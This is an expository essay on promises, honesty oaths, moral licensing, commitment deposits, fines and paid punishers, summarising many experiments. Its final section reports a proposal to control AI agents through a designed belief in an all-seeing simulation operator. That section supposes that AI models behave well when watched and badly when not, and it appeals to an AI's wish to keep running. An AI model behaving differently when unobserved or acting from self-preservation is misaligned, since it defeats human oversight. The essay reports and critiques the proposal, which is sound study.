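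According to self-perception theory, people act consistently because they learn who they are from what they do. Someone who agrees to promote a blood drive may come to see herself as helpful, and then give blood to stay that way. Monin and Miller's account of credentials also begins with a good act that improves a person's image, so they had to explain why the person sometimes goes on to act inconsistently with it.

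Monin and Miller argued that whether a good act leads to consistency or licensing depends on which act changes the meaning of the other. If a woman helps a friend move a chair and then refuses to help him move house, the refusal makes her earlier help look half-hearted, so she has a reason to agree. If Tom chooses a woman for one job and later prefers a man for a building site, the preference does not undo his earlier choice, and that choice makes the preference look innocent. Monin and Miller therefore expected consistency when the second act clearly tests the same quality as the first, and licensing when it is ambiguous. But Rotella and colleagues found that ambiguity made no clear difference to licensing.

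Donnelly and colleagues list other proposals from single studies:

| Licensing expected when people | Consistency expected when people |
|---|---|
| think of a concrete act | think of an abstract trait |
| recall something recent | recall something long ago |
| feel they have made progress towards a goal | feel committed to the goal |
| did good at no cost | did good at a cost |

The psychologists Daniel Effron and Paul Conway proposed that each of these conditions reflects whether a person is thinking about an act or about who he is. When Ferguson and colleagues sorted studies this way, the effects did not clearly differ (0.04 for acts and −0.06 for identity). Doing something good, rather than imagining it, seemed at first to produce consistency, but this difference was no longer clear once they accounted for other features of the studies.

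Fashions in research may explain some of the contradiction. In Ferguson and colleagues' first analysis, every study from before 2001 used the foot-in-the-door technique, and most of the later ones did not. Researchers who expected consistency may have discarded signs of licensing as failures, and later researchers who expected licensing may have dismissed signs of consistency in the same way.

### Commitments made to impress

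If Rotella and colleagues are right, licensing is most likely when someone makes a commitment in front of the people it is meant to reassure. A firm that publicly pledges to hire fairly may then worry less about how its next doubtful decision will look. The pledge does the most harm if the firm's critics also stop checking. In the earlier example, Karen had a rule for dropping sexist managers, but Tom's credential kept her from applying it when she had a real warning. She was right to give him some benefit of the doubt for a choice that had been hard to fake, but hiring an obvious star would not have justified it.

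In *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012) told some participants that they would soon have to do something that might look racist, such as turning down a black job applicant. These participants tried harder beforehand to show that they were not racist. A commitment that someone makes just before a temptation may therefore be a sign that they expect to give in.

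Publicity itself may be a drawback. Ferguson and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Kristofferson and colleagues in which people who had supported a cause in public did less for it after a second public request, while those who had supported it in private did more. This is a single study in a field where few results have held up, but it fits the finding from South India that neighbours trust regular worship more than dramatic sacrifice. Someone who has to renew a commitment every week has less chance to rely on the reputation he has already earned.

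A god who sees into people's hearts would know whether Tom had hired the woman out of fairness or for show. If licensing depends on fooling an observer, fear of this god should leave no room for it. Belief in a god who weighs good deeds against bad ones might leave plenty of room, because a believer could feel that his good deeds made up for a bad one. One experiment from 2020 found that people gave less to charity after sending "thoughts and prayers". Donnelly and colleagues also tested whether Christians give less after praying, but did not find licensing in that case.

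## Promises and honesty oaths without a penalty

A person who makes a pledge to impress an audience may stop keeping it once the audience is satisfied. If people keep promises even when nobody will find out whether they did, a commitment may not need a punisher. Economists have tested this by letting strangers make promises they can break without penalty.

### Free messages between strangers

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, paired students in California for a single anonymous game. Player A chose whether to trust player B. If A did not, each received $5. If A did, B could take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die for A, who then received $12 unless the die showed a one. B gained $4 by not rolling, so a selfish B would never roll, and an A who expected this would not trust B.

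The die also hid cheating, because each A learned only their own payoff, not what B had chosen. If two-thirds of the Bs roll, a quarter of the trusting As who end up with nothing have been unlucky, so none of them can be sure that B let them down.

In some sessions, B could first write a message to A. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version in which each player received $7 if A did not trust B, which made trusting less attractive.

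| | No messages | B could write to A |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted B ($5 version) | 56% | 74% |
| B rolled ($5 version) | 44% | 67% |
| A trusted B ($7 version) | 23% | 47% |
| B rolled ($7 version) | 25% | 49% |

Contact alone does not seem to explain the difference. When A wrote to B instead, 39% of the Bs rolled, no more than without messages.

Of the Bs who promised to roll, 79% did so, compared with 33% of those who could have promised but didn't. Part of this gap may exist because trustworthy people are more willing to promise. The economists Ismayilov and Potters argued from their own later experiments that this explains the whole gap, and that promises do not make anyone more trustworthy. But the total number of Bs who rolled rose considerably in Charness and Dufwenberg's sessions, and it should have stayed the same if messages had only revealed who was already trustworthy.

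Players may still have worried about what the experimenters would think of them, so other researchers repeated the experiment with a double-blind procedure meant to stop even the experimenters from linking choices to people. Their results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

### Guilt about letting someone down

Charness and Dufwenberg explain their results by guilt aversion, the idea that people feel guilty when they think they have given others less than those others expected, and act to avoid the feeling. Let *q* be B's estimate of the probability A assigns to B rolling. A roll is worth $10 to A on average, so B thinks A expects 10*q* dollars. If B doesn't roll, A gets nothing, which is 10*q* dollars less than B thinks A expected. If B feels each dollar of that shortfall as a loss of *g* dollars, then not rolling is worth 14 − 10*gq* to B and rolling is worth 10.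 B therefore rolls when *gq* is above 0.4.

After everyone had chosen, Charness and Dufwenberg paid the Bs for accurately guessing how likely the As had thought it was that B would roll. In the $5 version, the average guess was 46% without messages and 64% with them. For a B whose *g* is 0.7, the guilt of not rolling is equivalent to losing $3.20 at the lower figure, which is less than the $4 B gains by not rolling. At the higher figure it is equivalent to losing $4.50, so B rolls. A promise that A believes raises A's expectation of a roll, which gives B a reason to keep the promise.

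The guesses fit this account. In every version of the game, Bs who rolled gave higher guesses of how much the As had expected it than Bs who did not. But the choices may have shaped the guesses, since someone who has decided to roll may assume that others expected it.

People may also simply dislike breaking their word, whatever the other person expects. Charness and Dufwenberg doubt that this matters much, noting that poker players deceive each other without guilt because nobody at the table expects honesty. Their experiment cannot settle the question because a promise both commits the promiser's word and raises the other person's expectations. In a place where nobody believes promises, guilt aversion would give people little reason to keep them, but people could still keep them because they dislike breaking their word.

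### Switching partners after the promise

Vanberg (2008) separated the two motives in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* He had 192 students in Jena, Germany, play eight rounds, each with a different partner. In each round, the two players chatted by computer before learning which of them would decide. The computer then picked one to choose between the same options as before, now in euros: keep 14, or take 10 and roll a die for the other player.

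In half of the pairs, the computer first gave the decider a new partner, who had been chatting with someone else. The decider knew about the switch and could read the new partner's chat, but the new partner did not know about the switch. Someone who had received a promise therefore expected a roll just as much after a switch as before. If deciders only wanted to avoid disappointing people, they should have honoured promises made by someone else as often as their own.

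| Deciders who had promised to roll, and now faced | How strongly they thought the partner expected a roll (0 to 1) | Rolled |
|---|---|---|
| the person they had promised | 0.80 | 73% |
| a new partner with a promise from someone else | 0.76 | 54% |
| a new partner without a promise | 0.62 | 52% |

Participants kept their own promises much more often than they honoured other people's, although their partners' expectations were almost the same in both cases. Vanberg concludes that people want to keep their word for its own sake. He adds that guilt may still be the reason, if people feel guilty about breaking an obligation and not only about disappointing someone.

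Vanberg's evidence that people care about their word is stronger than his evidence that expectations don't matter. The last two rows differ by 0.14 in how strongly the partner seemed to expect a roll. In one of his models, a difference that large goes with about 6 percentage points more rolling. The observed difference in rolling was 2 points, but the last row contains only 56 decisions, so the margin of error is around 15 points and an effect of 6 points would have been easy to miss.

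Expectations did matter in a later experiment with 226 students in Rome. It added Vanberg's switch of partners to Charness and Dufwenberg's original game, in which only B could send a message. Bs who had promised to roll did so 74% of the time when they kept the same partner, 70% when their new partner had received a promise from someone else, and 59% when their new partner had received no promise. These students responded to what their partner had been led to expect, and it made no clear difference who had made the promise.

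The Rome researchers suggest that Vanberg's players had something closer to an agreement. Either player might have ended up deciding, so each could promise to roll if the other would, whereas the sender of a one-way message asks for nothing in return. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, but it has some support. Some of the same researchers had earlier repeated Vanberg's game with different chances of a switch, and their results agreed with his. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) used an unreliable random device to change what people could expect, and found that promisers were more generous when they would otherwise disappoint someone. Both motives therefore seem real, and the setting affects which one matters more.

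### What an honesty oath adds

An honesty oath is a promise to tell the truth, usually made to an institution rather than a partner. In Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*, the psychologist Janis Zickfeld cites witnesses in court and Dutch bankers as examples. A witness who lies can go to prison for perjury, so honest testimony does not show how much the oath itself contributes, but experiments can test this by removing the penalty.

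Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues ran the largest experiment, reported in *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024). They gave 21,506 people in Britain and the United States a short number-sorting task, which earned them 49 pence on average. The participants then reported their income and paid 35% of the reported amount as tax, which went to the Red Cross. There was no fine for underreporting, and the average participant could gain about 17 pence by reporting no income.

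Some participants took no oath. The others saw one of 21 oaths, which they could commit to by ticking a box or retyping the text. The plain version was a declaration that the person would provide honest information in the study, and most of the other oaths added to it.

| Oath | Share of income reported | People who under-reported | Clearly better than no oath? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% | |
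| Plain declaration | 85.0% | 27.5% | no |
| Names the income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% | yes |
| Says that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% | yes |
| Says that dishonesty takes money from the Red Cross | 88.5% | 22.2% | yes |
| Calls dishonest reporting fraudulent | 88.2% | 22.2% | yes |
| Says that most people think honesty is right | 87.0% | 24.3% | yes |
| Says that honesty avoids guilt | 85.8% | 25.0% | no |
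| "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% | no |
| Swears "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% | no |
| Promises honesty to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% | no |

Ten of the 21 oaths clearly increased honesty, raising the share of income reported by an estimated 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The most effective oath named exactly what people had to report. Its estimated gain falls from 8.5 to 7.4 points after a correction for luck, because chance probably inflated the highest of the 21 estimates.

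The effect of the wording is less certain. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the other oaths did clearly better than the plain one. The weak result for the oath about guilt is also little evidence for or against guilt aversion, because the oath reminded people of the feeling without changing what anyone expected of them.

Zickfeld and colleagues did not test the same sentences without a commitment, so some of the oaths may have worked as reminders or instructions. People who read "I understand that misreporting is forbidden" learn of a rule and may think of whoever enforces it. But the most successful oath mentioned no authority, which suggests that people do not need a reminder of an enforcer.

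The average oath raised the share of income reported only slightly, by 3.9 percentage points, a standardised effect (*d*) of 0.09. An earlier review of 124 results had found an effect of 0.27, which fell to 0.14 after correction for unpublished failures.

The researchers running the tax game knew what each person had earned, so some participants might have feared a consequence for lying. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem. Its seven studies asked 7,566 people in Britain, the United States and Mexico to report die rolls or choices they had made privately, so nobody could catch an individual liar. An honesty oath still reduced the odds of dishonesty by about 21%. If half of the people would have lied without the oath, about 44% would lie with it.

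Loyalty to another person can cancel out this gain. In the same studies, some people took the oath but also felt committed to a partner, who usually stood to gain from their lies. These people were not clearly more honest than people with neither an oath nor a partner.

### When a false message counts as a lie

An oath to tell the truth has little effect on people who don't think of what they are doing as lying. In *Truth-telling under Oath* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2019), one player, the sender, saw a die roll and reported it to another, the receiver. The receiver then picked a number, and the payments depended on whether it matched the roll. In one version, misleading the receiver gained the sender 1 and cost the receiver 5. In another, it gained both players 10.

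Before entering the laboratory or learning what the game was about, half of the 240 senders received a form asking them to swear on their honour to tell the truth throughout the experiment. All but five signed. Half of each group then read neutral instructions, and the other half read instructions that called a false message a lie.

With neutral instructions, the oath reduced false messages only from 34% to 30%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the instructions mentioned lying, it reduced them from 25% to 17%. Selfish lies fell from 35% to 17%, and lies that benefited both players fell from 60% to 37%. The number of senders who told the truth in all four decisions rose from 14 out of 60 to 32.

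People who had sworn and then read the neutral instructions seem to have noticed the conflict. Those who sent a false message typically took 37 seconds to decide, compared with 31 seconds for liars who had not sworn. Jacquemet and colleagues suggest that these liars knew they were lying but thought the game allowed it. In follow-up sessions where each person made only one decision, the oath did reduce lying, even with neutral instructions.

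This may also be why the most specific oath did well in the tax game. Someone who has promised "honest information" in general can tell himself that the promise doesn't cover a few pence of tax, but that is harder if he has promised to report that very income.

An oath may have little effect on people who lie whenever it pays. *Who'll stop lying under oath?* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2020) found in two other tax experiments that an oath changed the behaviour of people who lied some of the time but not the number of chronic liars. The large tax game fits this pattern less well, since the share of people who reported no income fell from 9.4% to 4.8% with the best oath. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* found that the kind of lie also matters. An oath reduced dishonest messages by future managers from 56% to 41%, a result of borderline significance. It more than halved selfish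 lies but had much less effect on lies that benefited both sides.

### The dispute about signing first

Many forms ask people to sign a statement of honesty at the bottom, after they have already written any lies. In 2012, five researchers reported that people were more honest if they signed at the top. They tested this in two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 people, and on 13,488 customers of a car insurer. Customers who signed first reported driving about 2,400 more miles than those who signed at the end. Governments around the world tried to use the idea.

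Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, ran six experiments with 5,794 people and found no benefit from signing at the beginning in any of them. One repeated the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people. All five of the original researchers co-wrote the paper. It also reported that the two groups of insurance customers had differed before the experiment began. Odometer readings averaged about 75,000 miles in one group and 60,000 in the other, a gap that random assignment would almost never produce in groups so large.

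In August 2021, Data Colada, a blog whose writers check published research, presented evidence of fraud in the insurance data. The journal retracted the 2012 paper on 13 September (Many Co-Authors, *Living #100*, 2023). In *Clusterfake* (2023), Data Colada's writers repeated that someone had fabricated the insurance data, though they did not know for sure who. They also gave separate evidence against the first laboratory experiment.

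The affair damaged confidence in research on honesty, but it concerned where on a form people sign, not whether an oath helps. Kristal and colleagues say they make no claim about oaths in general. Zickfeld's and Jacquemet's teams got their positive results by comparing people who took an oath with people who took none.

### A judge learned from earlier punishment

Most parents scold children who lie or break promises, so adults' guilt may be left over from a childhood fear of being scolded. Jacquemet and colleagues cite the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, who argue that moral reminders make people judge their own lies as "imagined spectators" would. On this view, someone who keeps a secret promise is still influenced by a punisher he imagines.

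People who keep a promise when there is no penalty for breaking it may still expect to be punished. Even a slight belief in a god who punishes severely could outweigh the $4 that a player gains by breaking a promise in Charness and Dufwenberg's game. A double-blind procedure does not remove this fear, because the god would still see what the player did. Vanberg's partner switch doesn't rule out this explanation either, since a god who punishes broken promises would also give people more reason to keep their own promises than a stranger's.

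The objection could also mean that punishment shaped the feeling long ago, although the person no longer expects any. The motive is then internal, whatever its origin. A woman who learned the piano from a strict teacher may keep practising after the teacher dies because she now wants to play well. If she learned to keep promises the same way, she would keep them even if she perceived no punisher. But her children might still need some punishment, or another kind of teaching, to acquire the same motive.

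Researchers could test the first version by measuring people's beliefs about punishment some time before the game. If those who are sure that no person or god will punish them keep their promises as often as everyone else, then expected punishment is not why people keep their promises.

Researchers could also test whether the motive weakens over time. Fear of a remembered punisher should weaken as people break promises and nothing happens, whereas someone who values honesty has no reason to change. In Vanberg's experiment, the share of players choosing the generous option, "Roll", fell by about 2 percentage points per round. Fading fear may explain the decline, but players also saw from their payments how often others had let them down, which may have made them less willing to be generous. A better test would hide all payments until the end of the experiment.

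A thought experiment helps separate fear of guilt from other motives for keeping a promise. Suppose Ben has secretly decided to break a promise to a friend, and someone offers him a pill that will remove all his guilt. If fear of guilt was his only reason to keep the promise, the pill removes that reason. If he still hesitates because the friend is relying on him, or because he gave his word, he cares about more than avoiding an inner punishment. Experimenters could approximate the pill by offering people a convenient excuse for breaking a promise and counting how many refuse it.

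### How long a pledge lasts

Most of this evidence covers a single session. In the large tax game, some people took the oath before a sorting task of at most two minutes, and others took it after the task, just before reporting their income. People who swore just before reporting declared 87.4% of their income, and those who swore earlier declared 85.0%, compared with 82.3% for people who took no oath. Swearing a couple of minutes earlier was therefore associated with a gain that was smaller by nearly half. The oath's effect may have faded in that time, or the oath may have seemed more relevant when it came right before the question about income. The difference between the two oath groups was also smaller than the researchers had decided in advance to treat as important, and they leave open how long the effect of an oath lasts.

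Jacquemet and colleagues cite field experiments in which small, freely made commitments had lasting effects on behaviour, but most of those commitments were not honesty oaths. In field trials, oaths and pledges against tax evasion, exam cheating and insurance fraud have had mixed effects or none. The oaths that Nigerian traffickers used could bind women for years, but the women believed that a spirit would kill them if they broke their word.

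Researchers could measure how long an oath works without a threat of punishment by tempting people to be dishonest an hour, a week or a month after they swore it, and comparing them with people who had sworn nothing. They could also remind half of the oath-takers of their promise. If only the reminded people stayed honest, the others had probably forgotten the oath rather than stopped caring about it. Until such evidence exists, an institution that relies on oaths has more reason to ask for a specific promise before each temptation, such as on every tax return, than to count on one sworn at the start of a career.

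## Staked money, fines and paid punishers

A person who doubts he will keep a pledge can back it with money. He hands over a sum, gets it back if he does what he promised, and loses it if he doesn't. This penalty requires less faith than a god's punishment, because anyone can read the contract and check the result.

### A deposit against smoking

In 2006 Green Bank, on the Philippine island of Mindanao, began offering smokers on the street a savings account called CARES. To open one, a smoker deposited at least 50 pesos, about $1, and the bank encouraged him to add what he would normally spend on cigarettes each week. He earned no interest and could not withdraw anything for six months, after which he was due to take a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned all his money if he passed and gave it to charity if he failed or didn't take the test.

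Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested the account on 2,000 smokers. The bank offered it to 781 of them, chosen at random, and gave another 603 a card with a frightening picture, such as a black lung. Everyone received leaflets on smoking, and the remaining 616 got nothing else. Of those offered the account, 83 (11%) signed up. By the end they had staked an average of about 550 pesos each, roughly a fifth of a month's income.

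| | Six months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Signers who passed the test | 29 of 83 (35%) | 21 of 83 (25%) |
| Rise in the pass rate among everyone offered the account | 3.3 to 5.8 points | 3.4 to 5.7 points |

The ranges reflect different assumptions about people who did not take the test. Between 9% and 15% of smokers who got only the leaflets passed at twelve months.

The twelve-month result is more convincing. Clients knew the date of the first test weeks ahead and could pass by giving up cigarettes for a few days. They had a day or two of warning before the second test, and by then nobody had money at stake.

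### Being offered a contract and signing one

The two rows of the table measure different things. The smokers who signed the contract were keener to stop than those who turned it down: 74% of them had said beforehand that they would quit within six months, compared with 48%. Some would probably have quit without the contract, so their pass rate overstates its effect. Comparing everyone who was offered the contract with everyone who was not avoids this problem, because the bank made the offer at random. But nine in ten of those offered the contract never signed, which makes any effect it had look smaller.

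The rise of 3.5 points is an average over everyone offered the account, including those who did not sign. If the offer affected only the 10.6% who signed, its effect on them was 33 points (3.5 divided by 0.106).

That figure is hard to reconcile with the number of signers who quit. A rise of 3.5 points among 781 people means about 27 extra passes at twelve months, but only 21 signers passed. Either the offer prompted some people to quit without signing, or the true effect is smaller than 3.5 points. Given the margin of error, the effect could be anywhere from about 0 to 7 points, so chance could easily explain the mismatch. Giné and colleagues warn that the offer may have influenced people who refused it.

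It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the money. Most clients had a weekly visit from a bank employee who collected their deposits, and some may have avoided smoking so that they wouldn't smell of cigarettes when the employee came. Only 4% of smokers signed the contract when the bank did not offer these visits. The picture cards had no clear effect on quitting, but the difference between the cards and the contract was not statistically significant. Two of the three researchers disclosed ties to a website that offers commitment contracts.

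Some clients started smoking again after their contracts ended. Of the 29 who passed at six months, 15 failed at twelve. One woman worked in a go-go bar where customers kept offering her cigarettes. She said that fear of losing her savings had helped her refuse, but she started smoking again after she got her money back.

Clients could also stop adding to their stake, since every deposit after the first was voluntary. Those who passed had staked 1,080 pesos on average, compared with 277 for those who failed. A larger stake may have helped people quit, but people who had already gone back to smoking also had good reason to stop paying in.

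### Why so few people sign

A later American trial found the same reluctance. In 2015 the physician Scott Halpern and colleagues reported on 2,538 smokers who were employees of the pharmacy chain CVS, or their relatives and friends. Some were offered up to $800 for quitting. Others were offered a scheme in which they deposited $150 of their own money and, if they quit, got it back with up to $650 more. About 90% of those offered the reward accepted it, compared with 14% of those offered the deposit. After six months, 15.7% of those offered the reward had quit, compared with 10.2% of those offered the deposit and 6% of those offered only the usual help. Yet among people who would have accepted either scheme, Halpern and colleagues estimated that the quit rate was 13 percentage points higher with the deposit than with the reward, which suggests that the prospect of losing their own money motivated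 people more.

A smoker can have good reason to refuse a CARES contract. If he plans to stake 550 pesos and thinks the contract would raise his chance of quitting from 10% to 35%, then by his own estimate he has a 65% chance of losing the stake, an expected loss of about 360 pesos. Because the contract adds only 25 percentage points to his chance of quitting, he should sign only if quitting is worth more than about 1,400 pesos to him. A smoker who is sure, rightly or wrongly, that he can quit alone sees no reason to sign.

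People are therefore most likely to accept if they want to change, expect to be tempted and think a penalty would help. Giné and colleagues found some sign of this. Of the smokers who signed, 66% already tried to avoid places that made them want to smoke, compared with 51% of those who refused. A community that relied on voluntary deposits to keep its members honest would have a worse problem, because a person who plans to cheat has no reason to sign.

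### A fine that increased lateness

A community can impose a penalty on everyone instead of waiting for volunteers. In 1998 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini recorded late pick-ups at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks (*A Fine is a Price*, 2000). The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay with any child still there. In the fifth week, six of the centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for parents more than ten minutes late. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. In the seventeenth week, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

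| Late arrivals per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled and stayed high after the fine ended, but most parents still came on time. Each centre had about 34 children, collected five days a week, so late collections rose from roughly 5% to 11% of the total.

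The best-known explanation is crowding out, in which a reward or penalty weakens an inner motive for the same act. Before the fine, parents may have felt that a teacher who stayed late was doing them a favour, which they should not abuse. Once lateness had a price, they could buy more of it without guilt. Crowding out explains the rise in lateness but not why guilt failed to return when the fine ended, so Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity".

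They also give an explanation that does not involve guilt. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents could only guess what would happen if they were late too often. They learned from the fine that the manager was mild. In the example below, being late is worth 15 shekels to a parent, and having the centre expel his child would be as bad as losing 3,000.

| Situation | Fine | Chance of expulsion he imagines | Expected loss | Does he come late? |
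|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fine | 0 | 1 in 100 | 30 | no |
| During the fine | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 13 | yes |
| After the fine | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 | yes |
| A fine with a credible threat of expulsion | 10 | 1 in 100 | 40 | no |

On this account, the parents had obeyed because they believed the punisher was harsher than he really was. The small, certain fine destroyed that belief, and removing the fine could not restore it. Gneezy and Rustichini say their data cannot be used to decide between the two explanations, although their paper's title fits the first better.

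Some evidence for crowding out comes from a separate experiment that involved no hidden threat. Gneezy and Rustichini gave people a flat fee to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Those who also received a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those offered nothing extra. The tiny payment may have led people to see the task as badly paid work instead of something they owed the experimenter.

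#### Doubts about the day-care study

The economist Ariel Rubinstein found it hard to believe that the study had taken place as described. In a passage that Econlib quoted in 2005, he complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. In Andrew Gelman's blog post *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), the psychologist Nick Brown finds it odd that the number of children in each centre never changed in 20 weeks. A reader reasonably replied that the published table gives only one figure per centre, which may simply be its enrolment, but this does not address Rubinstein's complaints.

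Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the study at ten centres, and the managers agreed to let Rubinstein telephone them. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), a draft, reports the same pattern. Lateness rose when the fine was introduced, and this time it rose further after the fine ended, by a statistically significant amount. The new data also covered individual families, and those who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness most. If the fine worked mainly by removing guilt, one might expect a larger change among punctual parents, although many of them may never have needed to come late. The draft strengthens the original finding, but it comes from the same researchers and is only a few pages long.

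Other researchers described the day-care fine to people online and asked what they would do. According to a reader's comment on Gelman's blog, most said the fine would make them more punctual and that they would return to their old habits once it ended. This is weak evidence against the field studies, because people may not know how a fine would change their behaviour.

#### A French town's fine

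A fine reduced late collection of children in Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris with 32 after-school centres. In *La construction d'une sanction* (2014), Deschamps and Pénin estimate that late collections fell from 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, the first year of the fine, a drop of about 40%. Only 11 centres had complete records for 2012, so the 2012 figure is an extrapolation. In those 11 centres, the January-to-May total fell from 271 to 157. Late collections rose at three centres, and the town had no unfined centres for comparison.

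The French fine differed from the Israeli one in several ways. Parents helped design it over a year. The town explained that staff had families to go home to, which presented lateness as a wrong to them. Parents paid 1 to 10 euros per quarter-hour, depending on their income, and the town warned that it could exclude the children of persistent latecomers. It never did, but the threat kept parents uncertain about the worst that could happen, as in the last row of the parent's table above.

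Any of these differences could explain the result. The higher price may have been enough, since a large enough penalty can work even if it crowds out guilt. If guilt deters a parent from being late as much as a 20-shekel fine would, and any fine removes that guilt, then a fine of 10 shekels makes him more willing to be late, but a fine of 30 makes him less willing.

The smokers' deposits may have avoided crowding out because the smokers chose the penalty themselves. A parent could treat the fine as payment for extra child care, but a smoker who forfeited his savings got nothing he had wanted when he signed. The higher quit rate six months after the bank returned the deposits suggests that the money did not destroy people's own reasons for quitting.

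### Paying people to punish

A penalty can also fail because people distrust the person who imposes it. In Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments, bystanders had to pay to punish. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) paid the punisher instead.

In the first experiment, 950 Americans each decided whether to keep $20 or split it equally with another player, knowing that a lottery would select some of the games for real payment. One of the five versions had no punisher. In two others, an unpaid third player could take money from the first player, whatever the first player had decided. The amount was $5 in one version and $10 in the other. The last two versions were the same, except that the third player received a bonus for punishing. The first player knew about the bonus but not its size.

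About 58% shared when there was no punisher. An unpaid punisher did not increase sharing (59%), and a paid one reduced it to 49%. The size of the penalty made no clear difference.

In a second experiment, with 668 people and repeated rounds, paid punishers punished more players who had shared, but also more who had kept the money.

| Chance of punishment | Unpaid punisher | Paid punisher |
|---|---|---|
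| Player kept the $20 | 51% | 72% |
| Player split it | 8% | 23% |

With a $10 penalty, these rates would leave a player who kept the money with $14.90 on average under an unpaid punisher, and one who shared with $9.20. Under a paid punisher, the figures would be $12.80 and $7.70. Keeping the money would therefore earn a player $5.70 more than sharing under an unpaid punisher, and $5.10 more under a paid one. Someone who knew these rates and cared only about money should have been slightly more willing to share under a paid punisher. Yet sharing fell as soon as paid punishers appeared, before players had seen how those punishers behaved.

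In a third experiment, Alam and Rai secretly programmed the punisher to punish everyone who kept the money and nobody who shared. A player ended each of the eight rounds with $10 whatever he did, so keeping the money only deprived the other player. Sharing increased over time, but people who thought the punisher was paid continued to share less than those who thought he was unpaid.

A change in the rules worked better. When Alam and Rai told players that the punisher could act only against someone who had kept all the money, sharing rose, and the difference between paid and unpaid punishers almost disappeared. The rule guaranteed that players who shared would not be punished, and it also made clear that the penalty was meant to discourage selfishness. The experiment cannot show which of these mattered more.

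The answers of 403 people who only imagined the game are further evidence that payment changes how people see the norm. When the punisher was paid, 72% thought the purpose of the game was to earn as much as possible rather than to reach a fair outcome, compared with 53% when he was unpaid. But trust in the punisher was only slightly lower when he was paid, and that difference could be due to chance.

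People who stood to benefit from sharing did not foresee this. Alam and Rai told 399 people in the receiving role to choose the version of the game they thought would earn them the most. Of these, 42.5% chose a paid punisher, 33% chose no punisher and 24.5% chose an unpaid one. Based on how players behaved in the first experiment, a receiver could expect $4.87 with a paid punisher and $5.84 with none. A community could therefore adopt bounties for punishment and keep them even as they made its members less cooperative.

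### What people must believe about a punisher

A punisher deters wrongdoing only if people expect to be safer when they obey. If breaking a rule gains a person *G*, the penalty is *H*, and he expects punishment with probability *q* if he breaks the rule and *r* if he keeps it, then the threat works when

(*q* − *r*)*H* > *G*.

A bonus for every punishment can raise both probabilities. If *q* goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and *r* from 0.1 to 0.6, punishment becomes more common, but the difference between *q* and *r* falls from 0.4 to 0.3, which weakens the threat. Alam and Rai apply their results to police forces that reward officers for meeting arrest or ticket quotas. Their experiments used small sums among American strangers, so they are only suggestive evidence here. A fixed salary should do less harm than a bounty, because a judge gains nothing by convicting an innocent person if the pay is the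 same for every verdict.

People sometimes obey without thinking well of the punisher. The trafficked Nigerian women obeyed, although others profited from their fear, because they expected the curse to strike only if they broke the oath. That belief was enough to make them pay, but it gave them no reason to think the debt was fair. Punishment can probably support a norm that people hold as their own only if they also believe that the punisher cares about the rule.

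Green Bank gave forfeited deposits to charity, so it had no direct reason to want smokers to fail the urine test. Giné and colleagues suggest that other providers could cover their costs out of forfeited deposits. But a provider would then earn money from each client who failed, and smokers might reasonably wonder whether the person reading their test wanted them to pass.

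## Believed punishers and readable rules for AI agents

Deposits and fines work only if someone can check what a person did. AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, already do more than people can check. In *A testable framework for AI alignment*, Habdank (2026) proposes giving them a belief, like that of religious believers, in a watcher who misses nothing. He calls the belief he designed for them Simulation Theology.

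### A simulator who protects humanity

The simulation hypothesis holds that our world is a computer simulation run by someone outside it. In Simulation Theology, Habdank, who works at the IT company DXC Technology, adds that the operator is training a collective human mind for work outside the simulation, and that every human life adds to the training. Engineers often train robots in a similar way, by letting thousands of virtual copies practise in a simulated world and then loading what the copies have learned into a real machine.

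AI systems have no part in this plan and cannot leave the simulation. If an AI killed or enslaved people, the training would become worthless, and the operator would step in or switch the simulation off, which would end the AI too. An AI that wants to keep running therefore has a reason to protect people, and it cannot hide anything from the operator.

Habdank lists ten elements of the belief and explains which loophole each one closes. For example, human lives must be varied, so that an AI cannot satisfy the operator by keeping people alive on something like a farm. Nobody inside the simulation knows exactly what the operator is measuring, so an AI cannot safely try to maximise it.

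Habdank expects this to work because he thinks current AI models resemble people with strong antisocial traits, who often behave well when they are watched and badly when they are not. He argues that some of these people also behave well in private because they believe God sees them. He writes that believers with psychopathic traits show "dramatically lower rates" of antisocial behaviour, but he cites Shariff and Norenzayan's 2007 experiment with religious words, which did not measure psychopathic traits.

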